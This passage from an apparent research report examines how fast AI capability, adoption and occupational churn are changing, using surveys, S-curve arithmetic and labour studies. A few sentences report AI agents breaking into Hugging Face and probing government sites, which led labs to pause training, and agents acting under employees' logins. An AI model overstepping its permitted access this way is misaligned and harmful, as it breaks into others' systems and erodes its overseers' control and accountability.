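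Even a reliable figure for researchers' output would not show how much faster AI models improve, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research labour would have to become about 5 times faster to double the pace of AI progress. It reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a doubling would take a speedup of about 8 times, and that Anthropic's own estimate implied about 40 times.

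If progress rises as a fixed power of labour speed, a twelvefold gain in that speed would make progress about 2.9 times faster on the first estimate, 2.3 times on the second and 1.6 times on the third. All three fall within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Staff could therefore be right about their own productivity even if the company's overall progress had only doubled. However, the polls are so weak that the estimates' agreement with METR's range proves little.

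### The mathematics results of November 2026

Mathematics is a good test of capability outside benchmarks because a computer can check a complete formal proof. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which software checks every step.

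Such a check rules out faulty steps, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof adds no hidden assumptions. Until mathematicians outside Anthropic have done that, the result is best treated as a claim. If it holds, it would be an extraordinary jump on a well-specified task, but weak evidence of progress on work with no clear right answer. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have examined public series of discoveries in mathematics, cybersecurity and algorithms to see whether language models have sped up discovery. Such series are more useful for comparing two periods than a single theorem is.

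### Power, pauses and waiting periods

METR saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new methods would hold Anthropic back within twelve months, but its view changed several times during the work and it is not confident. Over five years, electricity is a more serious constraint. Suppose a developer's largest training run at the end of 2026 draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and that the developer quadruples its compute every year while its chips do 40 per cent more work per watt each year. By the end of 2031 its largest run would use about 1,000 times the compute and need some 190 gigawatts, roughly twice the capacity of all American nuclear reactors. The developer could spread a run over more months and sites, but growth in compute would probably slow before then, and better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

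Laboratories have also deliberately paused training. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It paused training again in September, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It had still released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November.

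On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

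A six-week delay is small in itself, less than two ECI points at 15 points a year. A 90-day wait could matter more. Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training only a month or two apart, so with that wait its researchers would usually be working with a model one or two generations behind the newest, and better models would do less to speed up research.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify any of this. Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and it decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. According to thezvi, OpenAI has published figures on how its models' perplexity in pretraining has improved over time and asked other companies to do the same, which could help with verification. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts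 the next piece of text, so a lasting slowdown should show up as a flatter curve, provided companies report honestly and keep using the same test text.

Pauses could also make progress more uneven. A laboratory that stops training for three months but keeps improving its methods may release its next model later, but that model may be much stronger. The average speed over five years would hardly change, but the table of records would show a longer gap followed by a bigger step.

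## How fast people and firms adopt AI

Adoption, the actual use of AI by people, firms and public bodies, depends on much more than capability. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports that people booked 320 million rides through Uber in the week of Halloween 2026, while AI agents booked four. It also reports a few hundred agent orders at the delivery company DoorDash and a negligible share of bookings at Airbnb. Agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, so they were capable of booking a ride. But booking one takes a person about 50 seconds, according to Uber's finance chief, so an agent can save little time.

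### Why use trails capability

Reliability matters most where someone has to check the work. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes, and checking an AI system's attempt takes her 20. If the system gets 90 per cent of attempts right and she redoes the rest, she spends an average of 26 minutes per task (20 + 0.1 × 60). Raising accuracy to 99 per cent saves her only about five minutes more, because she still checks everything. If her employer then trusts the system enough to drop the check, her time falls from about 21 minutes to almost nothing. METR's headline time horizon uses a 50 per cent success rate, so a model can score very well on it and still need a checker.

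Whether an employer can drop the check also depends on who is liable for mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Agents make responsibility harder to trace. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports data from the security company Nudge Security showing that many agents run on the login of the employee who built them. The company's logs then show that employee's name even when the agent did the work.

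AI software is often cheap. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, 73 per cent of the owners who used AI paid nothing or less than $100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The larger costs come later, when a firm connects the software to its records, trains staff and reassigns work. Economists call these complementary investments because the software achieves little without them. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists implementation costs, legal uncertainty and trouble with existing systems among the main obstacles.

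Factory owners who bought electric motors often began by replacing the steam engine but keeping its belts and shafts. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work. Many firms seem to be at the first stage with AI. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives say that most companies have given workers AI tools but haven't figured out what to do next.

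### Computers, the internet and generative AI

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although newer technologies spread faster. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon a technology arrived while falling further behind in how intensively people used it. With AI, the delay in arrival has almost vanished, since anyone in much of the world could open ChatGPT on the day it came out. A lag is more likely to appear in how intensively people use AI.

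The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have made the most direct comparison with earlier office technology. They regularly survey Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents their results, shows that generative AI reached about 44 per cent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Adoption was faster partly because chatbots run on existing computers and internet connections, whereas employers in the 1980s had to buy each worker an expensive machine.

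In August 2026, 60.8 per cent of these adults used generative AI for some purpose and 40.5 per cent of workers used it for their jobs, but it took up only 5.3 per cent of all working hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows use at work rising from 33.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, so the August figure of 40.5 per cent is a surprising fall of nearly five points. With more than 4,000 respondents per survey, chance alone would seldom produce a fall that large. The cause is unclear, and the series also dipped in late 2024 before recovering.

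### What the surveys of firms count

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until the autumn of 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". The share of firms using AI by that definition rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to the think tank EIG. In November 2025 the bureau widened the question to any business function, including marketing and accounts, and the share was 17.3 per cent. Combining the two series would show adoption rising by 73 per cent in two months, mostly because the wording changed.

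On the wider question, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 per cent of firms used AI at the end of 2025. The share was 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) found that the bureau reworded its question again from 19 October, to comply with an executive order telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the next results, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent and "yes" fell to 24.2 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share of "yes" rose from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent, so whether adoption went up or down that fortnight depends on how one treats the firms that don't know.

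Short-run dips have misled people before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI use by large companies falling. Willison shows that, on the wider question, use by firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 41 per cent in October.

The bureau counts every firm equally, and more than half of American firms have fewer than five employees. In a hypothetical town where one company of 96 people uses AI and four one-person firms don't, one firm in five uses AI, but 96 per cent of workers are at a firm that does. If 40 people at the company use it themselves, the share of workers using AI is 40 per cent. All three figures are correct. Allen compares the real figures for late 2025: 18 per cent of firms used AI, 78 per cent of the workforce was at firms with AI, and 41 per cent of workers used generative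 AI themselves.

Adoption rates do not show how much firms rely on AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported that it had had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

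OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. The company chooses when to publish these figures. They exclude rival chatbots and AI built into other software, and they count someone who uses ChatGPT once a week the same as someone who works with it all day.

Figures on firms' use of agents are poorer still. Help Net Security reports that Nudge Security's client organizations with at least one agent had a median of seven. That figure excludes organizations with no agents and doesn't measure how much the agents are used. In Goldman Sachs's survey of small-business owners, 86 per cent used AI but only 18 per cent used agents. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) notes that all 2,473 respondents had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses,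 so they are unlikely to be typical. The counts from Uber and DoorDash have the advantage of recording actual transactions, but an agent using an ordinary web browser may be counted as a person.

### The S-curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, because few people know them, then faster as users show others what works, and slowly again when only the reluctant remain. The usual formula for this S-curve is

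share = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, m is the date at which the share reaches half the ceiling, and k is the underlying rate. With a ceiling of 100 per cent, k is the amount by which the log-odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), rise each year.

On the wider Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in late 2025 to about 22 per cent eight months later. The log-odds rose from −1.52 to −1.27, or about 0.38 a year. Another five years at that rate would add 1.88, bringing the log-odds to 0.61, or about 65 per cent of firms, by mid-2031.

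Adoption that follows an S-curve grows fastest in the middle. At this rate, the share of firms using AI grows by about 6.5 percentage points a year when it is 22 per cent and by 9.4 points when it is 50 per cent. The share would be about 25 per cent at the end of 2026 and 69 per cent at the end of 2031, a gain of 44 points. The gain over 2022–2026 cannot be more than about 25 points, even if no firm used AI at the start of 2022. Adoption could therefore rise much more in 2027–2031 than in 2022–2026 without any increase in the underlying rate.

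The 65 per cent result for 2031 is sensitive to small errors in the starting figures. If each of the two is off by 0.4 of a point, the result can be anything from 55 to 73 per cent. Using the early-October figure of 24.6 per cent as the end point instead raises the rate to about 0.48 and the result to 75 per cent. But the U.S. Census Bureau draws a new sample every year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, and the last one ended on 26 July, so some of the autumn rise may come from surveying different firms.

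The ceiling is also a guess. If only half of all firms will ever have a use for AI, the same two figures lead to 45 per cent by mid-2031. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 50 to 60 per cent of very large firms in information, finance and professional services already use AI. Further growth must come increasingly from smaller firms and from industries such as construction and hospitality, where the obstacles may be greater. The OECD projects that about 45 per cent of firms in its member countries will use AI by the end of the decade, up from 20.3 per cent in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). That implies a rate of about 0.23 a year, slower than in the example, which would take American firms to 48 per cent by mid-2031.

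The measure could also lose its meaning. Once ordinary accounting and email programs all contain AI, nearly every firm will be able to say it uses AI without having changed anything.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so their view allows for enormous effects, but over decades. They distinguish four processes: AI methods improve, developers build useful products, people and firms adopt those products, and the economy reorganizes to benefit from them. Faster progress in methods doesn't necessarily speed up the other three, because there is a limit to how fast people and institutions can change.

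"AI as Normal Technology" expects adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a sepsis-prediction program that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Developers need experience from real use to improve such products, and safety requirements limit how quickly they can gain it. Self-driving cars took many years to go from impressive demonstrations to a driverless service in a few cities.

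Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that generative AI was spreading unusually fast. Bick and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of American adults used it in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Two years later, the share of working hours is 5.3 per cent, although the methods may not match exactly. Even with this growth, diffusion could still take decades.

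Critics objected that hundreds of millions of people had taken up ChatGPT faster than any earlier product, and that calling AI "normal" made it sound harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a normal technology can be disruptive and unpredictable, and that having access to a tool is different from changing how one works. As evidence, they cited the fact that almost a year after reasoning models appeared in ChatGPT, very few users chose them on a given day. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor listed points of agreement with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress. They agreed, among other things, that an AI system able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether such systems will arrive soon, and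 what obstacles would remain if they did.

### How the gap could close abruptly

But an adoption gap that has lasted many months can shrink within a week when a supplier changes the default in a product people already have, as happened with reasoning models. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the share of ChatGPT's free users who used these models daily rose from less than 1 per cent to 7 per cent within days of GPT-5's release in August 2025. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically when a question seemed to need it, so users didn't have to learn or reorganize anything.

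Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more general version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Firms have to do tedious work to fit today's models into their business, and many put it off. He expected later models to act as "drop-in remote workers" that could join a company and learn its systems as a new employee does. He argued that if such models arrived before firms had finished adapting to the weaker ones, the economic effect could come as a jump. In that case, AI would do much of the complementary work that Narayanan and Kapoor think must take people years.

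A jump could also come when employers stop checking AI's work, which is the break Gates expects. If many employers use the same few models, they may stop checking at about the same time.

Remote work is a precedent for such a jump. Video calls had been cheap and reliable for years before the pandemic, but Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked only about 7 per cent of paid days from home in 2019. The share reached about 60 per cent in the spring of 2020, then fell by more than half but stayed far above its 2019 level. Habit and management had mostly been what held people back, and the emergency overrode both within weeks. But emergencies don't remove legal liability or make an unreliable product reliable, so the precedent fits office software better than medicine.

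Programming, where coding agents caught on during 2025, is the clearest case of fast AI adoption so far. Programmers can easily test code and undo mistakes before customers see them, and many choose their own tools. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably answer that they would expect quick adoption in such a field. Their view would be harder to defend if law, accounting or hospital administration adopted AI as quickly without first gaining those advantages.

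Slow adoption so far can't settle the matter, because both sides expect it before any jump. The yearly change in the log-odds of adoption would be more informative. A rise that stays roughly constant or shrinks from year to year would favour Narayanan and Kapoor, while a much larger rise in many industries within a year or two, with the survey questions unchanged, would favour their opponents. The share of working hours that involve AI is a better guide than the share of firms using it, which counts even trivial use. If the log-odds of the 5.3 per cent share of hours rose by 0.38 a year, as in the Census example, the share would reach about 27 per cent by August 2031. Doubling it in a single year would take a rise of about 0.75.

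Surveys would also need to measure how much AI output goes unchecked and how long firms take to put a new capability to regular use. If that delay shrank from years to months in regulated industries as well as in software, that would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view. Comparing start-ups with established firms would also help explain slow adoption, since start-ups have no existing way of working to reorganize. If start-ups used agents throughout their business while established competitors barely used them, the need to reorganize would be the likely obstacle. If neither group used agents widely, reliability or the law would be a better explanation.

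## How much the mix of jobs is changing

When employers hand work to AI, they need fewer people in some occupations and may need more in others. National surveys record each worker's occupation, so economists can measure how far the mix of jobs has shifted, whatever the cause. The mix in the American labour market changed faster in the early 2020s than in the 1990s, but probably not faster than in the 1950s.

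### Calculating churn

Occupational churn is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment:

churn = ½ × Σ |share at the end − share at the start|.

Suppose a country has three occupations, with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of workers, and five years later the shares are 45, 32 and 23 per cent. The changes are 5, 2 and 3 points, which add up to 10. Churn is half that total, 5 points, because every point one occupation loses is counted again as a gain in the others. At least 5 workers in every 100 would have to change occupation to turn the old mix into the new one. In practice, few may switch, because older workers retire from shrinking occupations and young people enter growing ones.

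Churn depends on the length of the window. If the three shares went back to their old values over the next five years, churn for the whole decade would be zero, even though it was 5 points in each half. It also depends on how finely statisticians divide up jobs, since splitting an occupation in two can raise churn but never lower it.

Sampling error raises churn too, because the formula ignores the direction of each change, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If two random surveys each sampled 60,000 workers in a country where the mix of jobs hadn't changed, chance alone would produce churn of about 1 point with 20 equal-sized occupations and about 5 points with 500. Averaging a year of surveys reduces the problem, but churn figures are comparable only if they use the same list of occupations and similar samples.

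Occupations are a better guide than industries to how much the mix of jobs is changing. Richter (2026), in *Where Are the Jobs?*, shows that the American information industry, which includes software publishing, film and telecommunications, lost 109,000 jobs in the year to November 2026 and was back at its 2015 size, but that many of its workers moved to similar work in other industries. A programmer who leaves a software company to program for a bank does not add to occupational churn, because only the industry has changed.

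### The first years after ChatGPT

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, published the best-known study of recent churn in October 2025. According to the newsletter writer Friedman, the study applied the churn formula, also called a dissimilarity index, to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate.

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, the Budget Lab's researchers compare the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with similar periods after the introduction of computers and of the internet. The mix of jobs changed slightly faster after ChatGPT's release than in the two earlier periods. But the faster change had begun before the release, so AI may not be the main cause. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, meaning jobs in which ChatGPT could save a lot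 of time on many tasks, hardly changed.

ChatGPT's release gives the AI series an obvious starting date, but computers and the internet entered offices gradually, so choosing a different starting month for them could change the comparison. Also, 33 months is too short to show a technology's eventual effect.

The Budget Lab has kept updating its work. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the data still mostly showed stability. Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn then adjusted for underlying differences between exposed and unexposed occupations and again found no link between exposure and total employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an analysis of 14 October also found no clear effect on employment.

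### American jobs since 1880

*Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether the present is unusual. It combines census records from 1880 to 2000 with later household surveys and sorts all jobs into about 20 groups that can be tracked over the whole period. Its measure adds up the size of the change in each group's share of employment, so its figures must be halved to match the formula above. For example, between 2012 and 2022 sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment, while business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent. Together these changes add 3.1 points to the paper's total but 1.55 points to churn as defined here.

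The US job mix was most volatile from 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transport's fell from 15 to 8 per cent as Americans switched from railways to cars. Those two declines alone imply churn of at least 20 points over the three decades, or nearly 7 points per decade. The job mix was most stable from 1990 to 2017. The 1990s and 2010s were among the calmest decades since 1880, and the 2000s were nearly as calm. ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017) had already found churn at a historic low in a separate series covering 1850 to 2015.

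When Alvin Toffler published *Future Shock* in 1970, the mix of jobs had just gone through the most volatile thirty years in this record. He was right that his readers had lived through exceptional change, at least at work, but that change then slowed for almost half a century.

The mix of jobs began changing faster again around the pandemic. Deming and colleagues found that it changed more between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, although the change between 2010 and 2019 had been among the smallest on record. Part of this contrast is due to the length of the windows, since at a steady pace the mix changes a third more in twelve years than in nine. Still, some recent changes were large. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 per cent of employment in the decade to 2023, while science, technology, engineering and mathematics jobs grew from 6.5 per cent in 2010 to nearly 10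 per cent in 2024.

Deming and colleagues thought it was probably too early for ChatGPT to have affected these figures directly. Shops were losing staff to online retailers before the pandemic, and lockdowns disrupted work in restaurants and offices. The researchers couldn't tell whether the faster change would last. If the pandemic caused most of it, some of it falls in the early part of the 2022–2026 baseline.

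Many people can suffer even when churn is low. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) cites estimates that cheap Chinese exports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American jobs between 2000 and 2007 and devastated manufacturing communities. Those losses were 1 to 1.5 per cent of American jobs, and they came in one of the calmer decades since 1880.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

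A change in one age group can easily disappear in national figures. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) ranked occupations by estimated exposure to AI and divided them into five groups. Their main data were payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American firms. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the sample throughout.

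Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19), compared with a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, which helps to rule out some other explanations. For example, if demand for what these occupations produce had collapsed, older workers should have lost jobs too.

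The gap grew because firms hired fewer young people. Fewer of them left or lost their jobs than before, in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tested rival explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen behind their employment in the least exposed fifth.

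| What the comparison allows for | Shortfall, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.7 |

Accounting for interest rates, which looked like a serious alternative explanation for the weak market for young workers, makes almost no difference to the result. Accounting for education changes it a lot, but this is hard to interpret because many jobs exposed to AI employ graduates. Something else may have hurt young graduates, or AI may have hurt them because it is good at what people learn at university. When all three factors are included, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a shortfall of 19, so the data are compatible with either no effect or the full 17.9-point shortfall.

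Exposed and unexposed occupations had also moved apart at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their results as early signs rather than proof of cause.

Their results are compatible with the Budget Lab's. The two most exposed groups' share of young workers' jobs has fallen from about 57 per cent in November 2022 to about 52 per cent, which is churn of roughly 5 points. But people aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4 per cent of the jobs in a similar ADP sample, so the shift adds only about 0.4 points to churn in the whole workforce, which sampling error in a monthly survey could easily hide.

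### Remote work, Denmark and the class of 2026

Jobs done on a computer are often both exposed to AI and easy to do from home. Employers may have hired fewer beginners because they are harder to train remotely. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler tested this explanation in *The Broken Ladder* (2026). According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, they found that juniors' share of hiring had fallen in AI-exposed jobs, but that exposure to remote work could explain the fall.

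When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the shortfall in young people's employment shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The two results are not directly comparable, because Lambert and Schindler measured the share of new hires who are junior, not the number of young people employed. Remote work could explain much of the change in that share but little of the employment shortfall.

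Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) compared Danish firms that encourage their staff to use AI with firms that don't. If AI is the cause, the firms that encourage it should have changed more. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they found the same pattern by age as in the United States, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged AI use. In American data, however, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed.

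Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't removes influences that affect a whole occupation. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have had different hiring plans. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may also stop hiring beginners because it expects to use AI later, or because competitors that use AI are taking its customers. In either case, the comparison would understate AI's effect.

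*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines whether 2026 college graduates had more trouble finding work. It compares Current Population Survey data for June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Unemployment among recent graduates is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

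Fairlie and Wu also compared new graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Older graduates look for work in the same professions, so a slump in those professions should affect them too. Young people without degrees are also new to the job market and face the same difficulties. If AI were shutting new graduates out of work, their unemployment should have risen relative to both groups. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, which raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points. They did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and how easily people could do an occupation remotely, which gives Lambert and Schindler some support.

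However, a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café does not count as unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among graduates of the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu also left out anyone enrolled in education, so a graduate who started a master's degree because the job market was poor would not appear in their figures.

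Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has clearly weakened, at least at the firms in ADP's data. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The evidence that AI is responsible is much weaker. The strongest evidence is that the losses are in occupations where AI automates work and not in those where people use it as a helper, a difference that neither remote work nor interest rates would obviously produce.

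### What churn misses

Churn measures changes in each occupation's share of employment, so it can miss even a large fall in total employment. If every occupation lost a tenth of its workers, the shares would stay the same and churn would be zero. It therefore needs to be read alongside the unemployment rate, which was 4 per cent in November 2026.

AI can even reduce churn. Suppose an occupation would have grown from 20 to 23 per cent of employment, but AI leads firms to stop hiring for it and it stays at 20. AI has changed the labour market, yet the mix of jobs looks more stable than it would have without AI.

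*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would imply. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Churn includes the 700,000 lost jobs but not the jobs that were never added. The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, and the researchers who made it say that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

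Announced job cuts don't capture missing hires either. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. The monthly count fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. Some firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others replace people with AI without announcing it.

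A job's tasks can also change while its title stays the same. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a doctoral dissertation at the research institute RAND, includes interviews about medical coders, who translate patients' records into standard codes for hospitals. AI now codes the simpler records, which beginners used to learn on. Hospitals still employ medical coders, so churn is unaffected, but the remaining coders handle harder records and new ones have fewer chances to practise. Surveys of how workers divide their time between tasks would detect this kind of change.

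Employers could also benefit from AI by paying people less, but the evidence on this conflicts. Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wages grew more slowly where people used AI most, with the largest effect on the low-paid, but it found no effect on employment. Only 11 of those occupations counted as highly exposed to AI, and the economist Ben Zipperer considers the sample too small to be convincing, according to Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026).

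The job site Indeed found the opposite in pay offers. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026) reports that advertised pay in exposed jobs had risen 5.7 per cent more than in other jobs since ChatGPT, after allowing for changes in the mix of occupations. The difference fell to 2.4 per cent after allowing for job title and seniority. The lower figure is more informative, because if firms advertise fewer junior jobs, average advertised pay rises even though nobody gets a better offer. It still covers only new vacancies, not the pay of people already in jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had data on actual pay, found that firms had adjusted the number of young workers rather than their base salaries.

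### What would mark a break from 2022–2026

Doug Elmendorf, a Harvard economist and former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effect on the labour market so far has "very little predictive power" for the next five years. That is a good reason to decide now which signals to watch instead of extrapolating from the present trend.

The fairest comparison of churn uses annual averages from the Current Population Survey to measure change from 2022 to 2026 and from 2027 to 2031. Both periods contain four years of change, and neither starts in 2021, when the pandemic still distorted employment. The calculation should use about 20 broad occupational groups, both to limit sampling error and because the US government is due to revise its detailed list of occupations in 2028.

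Churn at least 50 per cent higher than the baseline would be a reasonable signal of a break. A smaller increase could too easily come from sampling error or an ordinary recession. Linking the increase to AI should require at least half of it to come from occupations that researchers had classed before 2027 as exposed. Churn at or below the baseline would count against the claim if unemployment had not risen sharply.

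For young workers, the gap in the ADP data grew at a rate of nearly 6 per cent a year between November 2022 and June 2026. If researchers reset it to zero in January 2027 and it grew at the same rate, it would reach about 25 per cent by the end of 2031, so a larger gap would mean that the decline had sped up. This threshold is demanding because everyone leaves the 22–25 age group within four years. A single drop in hiring would widen the gap for about four years and then the gap would level off, so a gap above 25 per cent would require hiring to keep falling. The new gap should also remain statistically significant after allowing for education and remote work, which the present gap does not.

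A gap among experienced workers would be a clearer break. For people aged 35 to 49, employment in the most and least exposed occupations has grown at nearly the same rate since 2022, with standard errors of about 3 points. A 10-point shortfall in the most exposed occupations would be well outside that margin, and it would also show up in national churn. If the shift among young workers spread to every age group, it would add about 5 points to churn instead of 0.4, assuming exposed jobs made up the same share of employment at all ages.

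Job advertisements change too quickly to serve as the main signal. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40 per cent in July to 29 per cent in the September edition. A full year of postings could still give early warning, because employers stop advertising jobs before the number of people in them falls.

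## How long laws and public bodies take to respond

Officials can easily overlook changes that don't show up in employment figures, such as the shift in medical coders' work. Even when they notice a problem, they may need years to pass a law and start enforcing it. Institutional lag is the time between a change and a working response from a legislature, regulator, court or other public body. In 2022–2026 it ranged from under three weeks to more than three and a half years, and it was much shorter when officials could use an existing law.

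### Theories of lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that tools and machines usually change before the laws and customs people need to live with them. By about 1870, for example, factory machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers, but an injured worker could usually get money only by suing and proving that the employer was at fault. Most states didn't introduce automatic compensation until after 1910, about forty years later.

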